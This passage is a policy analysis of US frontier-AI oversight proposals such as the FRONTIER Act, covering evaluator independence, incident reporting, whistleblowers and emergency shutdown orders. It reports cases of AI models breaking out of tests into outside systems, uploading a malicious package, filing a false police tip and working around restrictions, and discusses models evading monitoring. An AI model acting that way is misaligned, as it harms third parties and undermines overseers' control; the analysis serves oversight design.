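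Selling other services to the companies they audit can compromise auditors' independence. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit. After Enron collapsed amid an accounting scandal, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to audit clients and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but it let companies keep paying their auditors. Anyone choosing verifiers for AI developers should likewise ask what else those verifiers sell and to whom.

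### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so the law lets it delegate some of the work. At Boeing, a unit of company employees approved designs on the agency's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to that unit.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful but still let it act on a reading from a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not learn how much it had changed. Bad sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

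The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report described representatives who knew of problems and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that tightened the FAA's control over these representatives and limited delegation for new safety-critical features.

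The comparison with independent verifiers is imperfect, because Boeing's representatives were employees whose careers depended on the company, while licensed verifiers would be less dependent on the developers they check. Delegation also wasn't the only cause of the crashes. Boeing's engineering errors came first, and commercial aviation had an excellent safety record for years under the same general system.

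The Boeing case is relevant to AI because it involved a change that nobody reported. A frontier developer modifies its models and safeguards much more often than Boeing modifies an aircraft, so an assessment of last month's version may no longer apply. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to file a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer holds, but the verifier has to learn of the change first. Requiring developers to notify the verifier of material changes before making them would address this problem.

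The FAA also came to rely on Boeing's engineers to understand Boeing's aircraft. An AI agency that licensed verifiers but employed few specialists of its own would be in a similar position and would struggle to tell whether the conclusions in the verifiers' reports were right.

### Evaluators whom the government assigns

Trahan's November 2026 revision of the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators to developers. Her release of a section-by-section summary, carried by Targeted News Service on November 19, said the full text would follow. Assignment is the reform closest to the Gujarat experiment. It also addresses the weakest part of the July bill, because an evaluator gains nothing from a reputation for leniency if developers can't choose who evaluates them.

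Competition improves quality, as supporters of a verifier market would argue, but only in the ways the buyer wants, and a developer close to a launch may want a quick and friendly report. Competition would serve the public better if verifiers competed for the government's approval and assignments went to those whose past findings held up when a second team repeated the work.

Assigning evaluators to developers also creates problems. An evaluator who works at one developer one year and at its closest rival the next will know valuable trade secrets, so the agency would need strict confidentiality rules and probably a ban on taking a job with a competitor soon afterwards. It would also have to match skills to risks, since an excellent cybersecurity team may be poor at judging biological dangers. Purely random assignment therefore makes less sense here than it did for chimney readings. If only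 two evaluators exist, choosing between them would make little difference, but it would still help if developers didn't control their pay.

Officials who pick the evaluator can choose one for political reasons. A published rule for assigning evaluators, with written reasons for any exception, would limit this.

### Government inspectors

The government could instead employ the inspectors itself. Khan observes that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Inspecting so few companies is manageable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and it rotates them after a set number of years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Government inspectors would have no client to lose, and they could use classified knowledge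 about weapons that a private firm might never see.

The usual objection to the government doing the checking itself is that it would have to compete for specialists with companies that pay far more. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by the Office of Rep. Trahan, argues that federally required third-party evaluation is a good way to build capacity fast. Third-party evaluation is probably faster for the first year or two, because organisations such as METR already have teams, but most of that advantage would be lost under the July bill's timetable.

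Inspectors who are independent of developers may still face pressure from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on November 8 that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and describes it as an independent division of the department. Informal reporting is hard for outsiders to monitor, and an inspector who expects a call from the White House may hesitate to issue a report that embarrasses a company it favours or helps one it doesn't. Private verifiers are less exposed to this pressure, although the official who licenses them is also a political appointee.

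Even good inspectors need the power to make companies act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. AI developers could also leave problems unfixed if their inspectors can only recommend corrections.

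### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators for every frontier developer and immediately committed Anthropic to the step. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) records that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation.

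An outside inspector based at the company can learn of problems earlier than an auditor who comes once a year and sees the records the company kept. The inspector can watch a model during training, talk to the engineers and hear about a problem before anybody writes a memo. If an outsider had had that access when Boeing changed MCAS, the FAA might have heard about the change.

On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The announcement acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to fund them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access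 and that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was also working as an evaluator. The update describes the White House accord, which includes an external audit layer, as a related pledge.

The same update says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits this standard poorly. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, so a damaging finding about Claude could cost Accenture sales. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest at Enron, and a statute should probably prohibit such conflicts.

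METR has fewer commercial ties. It is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them for its research. It also has more experience than most. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models.

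In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These friendships create a real conflict of interest, but one that is hard to avoid when so few people understand frontier models. The lack of authority is more serious. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have a legal right to be in the bank, while METR needs Anthropic's permission to be in its offices.

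The published results so far give some support to both sides. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But the company can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On November 5, METR published its study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company. According to that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

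That reason is plausible, and may even improve safety if it slows a race. METR also had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is much better than saying nothing. But readers have to take the central judgement on trust, and METR itself says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

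A law could keep the advantages of this arrangement and remove most of its weaknesses. It could give evaluators a right of access that developers cannot withdraw, set their terms of service, pay them from the common fund and protect them from retaliation. It could also send the unredacted report to the government, as the FRONTIER Act would for verifiers, so that at least one outside reader could check the evidence behind the conclusions. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks and became binding only later. They add that in most AI laboratories today, an outsider who disagrees can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

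## What should developers have to publish and report?

Evaluators inside a company can see its problems directly, but everyone else depends on disclosures. Published documents let customers, researchers and journalists compare developers and hold them to their promises. Confidential reports to an agency can include details that would help attackers or rivals, and they can reach officials while there is still time to act. Disclosures by employees are a check on both, because a company can leave a bad result out of a document or never file a report. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has detailed rules for company disclosures but no protection for employees.

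### Documents for the public

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the bill text that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published, the report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also list each catastrophic risk assessment the developer conducted under its safety framework, with the results and the extent of third-party involvement.

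The extra cost for large developers should be small. California's SB 53 already requires a similar report, and developers can include it in a system card, the long technical document many companies publish with a new model (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

Smaller frontier developers' reports could be nearly empty. Only large developers must have a safety framework, and the only risk assessments a report must include are those conducted under one. A smaller company could therefore list its model's languages and release date without saying whether the model can help someone make a weapon. A simple fix would be for Congress to require every report to state whether the developer tested for each main danger.

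The bill forbids developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in a transparency report, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. The phrase "false impression" is useful because a report can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, a company might violate this rule if it ran ten tests and published only the nine with reassuring results. The rule does not cover claims a company makes outside these reports. SB 53 also forbids lying about whether a company complies with its own framework, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains.

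### Redactions and who can check them

A developer could redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Some redaction is necessary. For example, if a test found that a model correctly guided people through 9 of the 12 steps for growing a dangerous virus, the developer should remove the steps but can safely publish the score.

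For each redaction, the developer would have to describe what it removed and why, keep the removed material for five years, and send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy. At least one official could then check whether the company had removed the score as well as the steps.

But that official would have no clear power to make the company publish the score. The bill's process for disputing redactions applies only to reports by independent verification organisations. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide. The bill does not specify what happens if the redaction was excessive.

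The standard for redactions is also looser for developers. A redaction in a verifier's report must be "reasonably necessary", but the rules for a developer's own report contain no such condition. The Under Secretary could narrow this difference through regulations on redactions, but it would be safer for Congress to apply the same test and dispute process to every published document and set a deadline for publishing a corrected version.

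### Confidential reports to an agency

Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents. Officials need the summaries to learn about dangers from models the public can't see, and the incident reports to respond when something has gone wrong.

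The bill limits access to these reports to officials who need them but, unlike verifiers' reports, they have no explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. The general exemption for confidential business information would probably protect much of the material, but a developer deciding how frankly to describe a security flaw would want more certainty. California exempts such reports from its public records law, though Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state can share incident reports with its legislature, its governor and the federal government.

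From 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Readers may often be able to guess which company was involved because there are so few frontier developers.

### What counts as an incident

Most governments have not imposed reporting duties on the companies that build AI models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, surveyed places that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found on general-purpose AI are in binding law. Governments generally add reporting duties to channels they had already built for other purposes, so the duties fall on the businesses that the older rules covered. A bank might then have to tell its supervisor that an AI system had failed,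 while the developer that had seen the same fault in testing would not have to report it to anyone.

The EU and the American laws do put the duty on developers, but their triggers differ considerably. The EU column below combines the AI Act with the deadlines in its code of practice, which bind only companies that signed the code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
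|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does loss of control count? | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same as California | Only if it leads to a listed harm, such as a serious cyberattack | Yes, even without harm |
| Does theft of weights count? | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same as California | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, even without harm |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours |
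| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes | Disputed, because of the research exemption | Yes |
| Do near misses count? | No | No | No, but one may oblige a company to reassess its safety framework | Some do, such as a harmless escape |

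All three American texts also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Illinois uses California's triggers and New York's 72-hour deadline. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California shortens its deadline to 24 hours for an imminent public threat. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that report goes to law enforcement.

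The condition about death or injury makes the state laws much weaker than they appear. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone died or was injured. By then the thieves might have been running the model for months. Removing that condition is probably the FRONTIER Act's biggest improvement on the state definitions.

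Congress could also pass a reporting rule as a separate bill. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed one in June 2026. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that he thought a separate bill might have a better chance of bipartisan support.

### The 2026 break-ins under each definition

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how much depends on these definitions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the four misconfigured cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had internet access by mistake and broke into real outside systems. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

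On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions by its models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the unintended actions minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

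Other developers besides Anthropic had this problem. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and entered Hugging Face in July. Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google also confirmed one, which The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

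None of Anthropic's four break-ins appears to meet the definition of a reportable incident in the California, New York and Illinois laws. There were no reported injuries, nobody stole model weights, and the damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment, so the deception trigger would not apply. California therefore could not have required a report, and neither could the other two states if their laws had been in force.

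The EU's code of practice lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory such as Anthropic would have had to send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Anthropic could argue that the break-ins were not serious enough, or that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers them. The false tip would probably not fit any of the EU's categories, because it caused no serious harm.

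What developers would have to report under the FRONTIER Act depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, reads the term to include any model that breaks out of its testing environment. That reading fits OpenAI's case well, since its models escaped through a software flaw.

It fits Anthropic's cases less well. The company had connected Claude to the internet by mistake, so Claude did not break out of anything. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk lists "evading control" separately from a cyberattack conducted without meaningful human oversight, so a lawyer could argue that Claude had carried out an attack without evading control. On that reading, one company would have to report a break-in and another would not, even if the victims suffered the same harm. Congress could prevent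 this by defining loss of control as any significant action outside the limits a developer intended, whether the model broke those limits or the developer failed to set them up properly.

Another problem is that Anthropic may not have to report the false tip, because Haiku is its line of smaller models. If Haiku 4.5 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, it is not a frontier model under any of the American texts, and Anthropic would owe no incident report, whatever the model did.

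Even if the model were covered, a legal deadline might not have shortened the delay much. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose a model files a false tip on July 10 and the company finds it in its records on September 7. The company could comply by reporting as late as September 10, two months after the event.

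The police might still have heard nothing, because none of these laws contains a general duty to tell the victim. State data-breach laws require companies to notify the people affected, and an AI law could require developers to notify outsiders whose systems a model has entered or misused. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed its break-in first and that OpenAI published its account five days later. If OpenAI had learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face's announcement, a 72-hour rule would have required it to report to the government about two days before it published that account.

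### Near misses

Aviation shows why events that hurt nobody are worth reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

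Something similar may have happened in AI in 2026, when models from four developers entered outside systems within a few months. If a report of the first case had been shared promptly, the other developers might have checked whether their own test environments were really closed.

A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require developers to report near misses, and that neither has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. The second gap matters for incidents like those Anthropic disclosed in October. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Forty such incidents would suggest a tendency that the developer ought to correct, even if each one looks like a minor fault.

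Requiring developers to report every near miss within 72 hours would overwhelm an agency with trivial cases, since models run into restrictions constantly. A quarterly log would be more practical. Developers could group similar events, describe the most serious ones and state how many runs they had monitored. The agency would need the number of runs to compare escape rates across companies. A company that reports 2 escapes in 50 monitored runs has a rate of 4 percent, while one that reports 10 in 1,000 has a lower rate of 1 percent despite having more escapes. The log would fit naturally in the FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries of internal risk.

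Someone also has to follow up on the reports. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the bill for granting no investigative authority, such as subpoena power. This is slightly overstated, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after an incident. For other developers, the agency would mostly have to rely on what they chose to include in their reports.

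The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the federal government created in 2022 to study major hacks, had no subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 while it was still investigating a breach of US telecom companies. A new bipartisan bill would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

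### Penalties and candour

An agency wants to punish carelessness, but it also wants careless companies to report what happened. These aims conflict because a frank report can become evidence against the company that wrote it.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System encourages reporting by protecting people who come forward. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA will usually waive a fine or licence suspension for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and it excludes anyone with another violation in the previous five years. The FAA tried to run a similar programme itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA has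 received more than two million reports since 1976.

The comparison is limited because the aviation system protects individuals, while the AI laws put the reporting duty on companies. The aviation system also relies on anonymity among hundreds of thousands of workers, which a handful of frontier developers can't have. Another FAA programme is a closer match because it lets an airline avoid a fine if it promptly discloses its own unintentional violation and fixes the cause.

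Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that failed to report could owe up to $1 million a day. Reports would go to the Commerce Department and to any state attorney general who had opted in to receive them, and nothing in the bill would stop those officials from using a report in a case against the company that filed it. Developers would probably still file, but they would have their lawyers remove candid statements first.

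The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 has a better balance. It gives companies such as utilities and hospitals 72 hours to report a major cyber incident, and it bars regulators from using the report itself as grounds for enforcement. If a company doesn't report, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue a subpoena, and the government can use the information it obtains against the company. An AI law could copy this, but it should not protect reports of incidents that cause injury or major damage, so that a company couldn't escape punishment for a disaster by reporting it quickly.

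The same law also shows how rulemaking can delay a reporting duty. Congress left CISA to define which incidents companies must report, and the duty could not begin until the agency had finished its rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, but in June 2026, four years after the law passed, Khan observed that there was still no settled definition.

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this risk because the definition is in the bill, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to submit reports. The drawback is that terms such as "loss of control" are ambiguous. Congress could put a definition with several examples in the statute, so that developers have something to follow from the start, and let the agency add to it later.

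### Hiding problems and not looking for them

A reporting duty could make safety worse if companies learn that finding problems hurts them. A developer that monitors its models closely will have more incidents to report than one that barely looks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also warns of a risk specific to AI, that a company under pressure to reduce escapes might train its models against the ones it detects, and some models could learn to misbehave only when nobody is watching. The number of reports would fall whether or not the models had learned to do this.

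A simple calculation shows when hiding an incident would pay. Let *R* be what a company loses by admitting it, *q* the chance that a hidden incident becomes known anyway, and *F* the fine for hiding it. If the company cares only about money, it will report when

*R* < *q* × (*R* + *F*)

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, and outsiders discover one in five hidden incidents. The fine for hiding an incident would then have to exceed $200 million to make reporting cheaper. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a fine would take more than 200 days to exceed that amount. Under California's maximum of $1 million per violation, hiding the incident would be cheaper unless the chance of discovery were above 98 percent.

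These figures are invented, and many companies report problems because they think it is right, or because they fear much larger losses if the public finds out later. But under the formula, higher fines are only one way to encourage reporting. Protection for prompt reports lowers *R*, and whistleblowers raise *q*. If the chance of discovery rises from one in five to one in two, the fine needed drops from $200 million to $50 million.

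Reporting rules don't help if the company never discovers the incident. The FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" test would catch a developer that has the facts and refuses to draw the obvious conclusion, but not one that never collects them. Under a should-have-known standard, the reporting period would start when a reasonably careful developer would have found the incident. US health privacy rules already treat a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day it would have known about it "by exercising reasonable diligence".

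In the Philadelphia case, the standard would require someone to decide how quickly a careful developer should notice that its model has submitted a form to a police website. A few days seems reasonable if the model has live internet access, since software can automatically flag messages to outside sites. The agency should set minimum rules for keeping and reviewing records of these messages, because otherwise each case would become an argument about what "careful" means.

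The standard is harder to apply after release. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents widen the information gaps between a model's developer, the companies that build systems on it and the companies that use those systems. A customer might see an agent break into another company's network and never tell the developer. A fair rule would require the developer to make reporting incidents easy for customers and to act on their reports, but not to know everything that happens on their computers.

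### Disclosures by employees

Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a company skipped a test or decided not to report an incident, and they can lose a lot by speaking up. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. A whistleblower law should therefore make it impossible for employees to sign away their right to report safety concerns.

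California's SB 53 lets safety staff sue over retaliation. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. But it protects a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes that the company has violated the law or that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger to the public. The break-ins of 2026 were apparently not reportable under SB 53, so an employee who told officials about them might have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU's AI Act is broader, since it extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to reports of any breach of the Act.

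The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released in June, included similar protections in a subtitle on transparency, verification and whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed employee protections among the draft's main requirements for frontier developers. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the protections covered the whole industry, employees could not waive them, and they had no expiry date. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill that followed the draft, dropped them.

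The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, report critical safety incidents through the Under Secretary's confidential channel. It sets up no channel for reporting other violations, such as a misleading transparency report, so Americans for Responsible Innovation is nearly right to object in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. The bill also would not stop a company from firing an employee who reported an incident. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so an employee could be fired over a report that nobody reviewed.

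Restoring the June provisions would fix the retaliation problem. Congress should also require the agency to read every report from a current or former employee, and should allow employees to disclose trade secrets to the agency without breaking their confidentiality agreements. Some reports will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge. Officials can check them against the company's filings, and an employee's report may be the only sign that a filing is missing.

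## When should the government be able to stop a model?

Evaluations and incident reports prevent little harm if nobody can act on their findings. The US government has already forced frontier models offline once, using powers written for other purposes. In June 2026 it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let the model find software flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

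*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. Export law did not require the department to hear from Anthropic first, and it exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review. A purpose-built power could be narrower and fairer, but current proposals differ on how strong it should be.

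### From no power to a licence

OpenAI's blueprint lets the developer decide whether to release a model, even after a bad government evaluation. The best argument for this is that it keeps officials from misusing a power to block releases. Companies may also be more willing to show their worst results to a tester who can only give advice. A developer that ignored a published warning would give plaintiffs strong evidence if the model later hurt someone. But the arrangement works only if companies follow the advice even when it means giving up a launch.

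Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act favours orders to make specific corrections. Most safety problems can be fixed with much less than a shutdown. In June, for instance, officials with this power could have told Anthropic to close the bypass by a set date, and people who used Fable 5 for other work could have kept using it. Because an unnecessary correction usually does little harm, officials can reasonably order one on modest evidence.

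Corrective orders need a standard, or officials will have to invent a remedy each time. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. An official could then order a company to install a safeguard that the rules already require. This would work less well for loss of control, because nobody yet knows a reliable way to remove a model's tendency to deceive.

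An emergency order is suitable when there is no quick fix or the danger is too immediate to wait for one. It can take effect within hours, and a mistaken order expires automatically.

Anthropic favours a power to block or reverse a release. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs. He wrote that a release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" if the model falls short of high standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could act when

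- a developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- or an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The main advantage is that most of these grounds are facts a court can check. The framework also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. That would restrain a biased official, but it would also prevent an official from acting on secret intelligence that terrorists were using a model its evaluator had cleared.

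The draft bill that leaked in October was narrower. It would have let the government block only models that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Critics cited in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused Anthropic of letting technology firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable. This is partly unfair, since the threshold describes a risk and officials could act before anyone died. But a model likely to help someone kill 30 people would fall below it, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same gap.

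Under licensing, officials would have to approve a model before its public release. Executive Order 14409 does not authorise this. The argument for licensing is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Licensing would also require developers, who hold the information about their models, to produce the evidence on safety. If officials had to prove danger instead, developers would benefit from officials' ignorance.

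### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has the most detailed provision before Congress for stopping a model. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The table shows the timeline of such an order if each step takes as long as the bill allows.

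| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the order | The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice, a chance to respond and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too close for that |
| Day 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| Day 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
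| Day 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| Day 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request came on day 10 |
| Day 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order, with full written findings, has replaced it |
| Day 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it, for up to 90 days at a time, on a fresh finding |

A provisional order can end sooner. It lapses seven days after the Secretary decides the hearing, and the Secretary must lift any order once the developer has met its conditions. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. These rules would make it hard to keep a model offline indefinitely through repeated provisional orders.

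The order can be limited to certain users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, or apply only while a named safeguard is missing. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions and any later model trained substantially on the original's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming a slightly altered copy.

The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, that covers a present risk of harm that is years away. A Secretary could argue that almost any model with a serious weakness qualifies, while a developer would insist that "imminent" has its ordinary meaning. Congress could settle this by requiring that the harm be likely to occur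 before a slower remedy could prevent it.

At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, which is a low standard. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending contractors, where it means roughly enough information to support a reasonable belief. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may preside, so the department would be judging its own order.

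Except for some constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, which may take 45 days. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days but would have no deadline for a decision. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge would consider whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, but would not decide afresh whether the model was dangerous.

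Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation lasting 45 days. A leading developer might be able to afford that. The criminal penalty would probably do more to make executives comply. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to, could face up to ten years in prison.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objects that the bill lets officials see a lot but act only on large events. For example, OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the Secretary could have restricted the models only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A power to order corrections after any reportable incident would fill most of this gap.

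### A shutdown order from Homeland Security

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a shorter bill on the same subject. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation.

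The bill would also require developers of the most powerful models to have a working "kill switch", and fine those without one up to $2 million a day. This is its best idea, because an order to stop a model is useless if the company can't carry it out, and a model may be running in several data centres, inside customers' software and as thousands of separate agents. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* stresses that somebody has to test the shutdown procedure in advance, and Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact". Regular drills could also reveal which hospitals or utilities would need a substitute if a model went offline.

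The weakness of the Lieu-Moran bill is that it leaves CISA, the cybersecurity agency inside Homeland Security, to decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Given the agency's long delay over its cyber incident rule, a shutdown power that depended on its rules could take effect very late.

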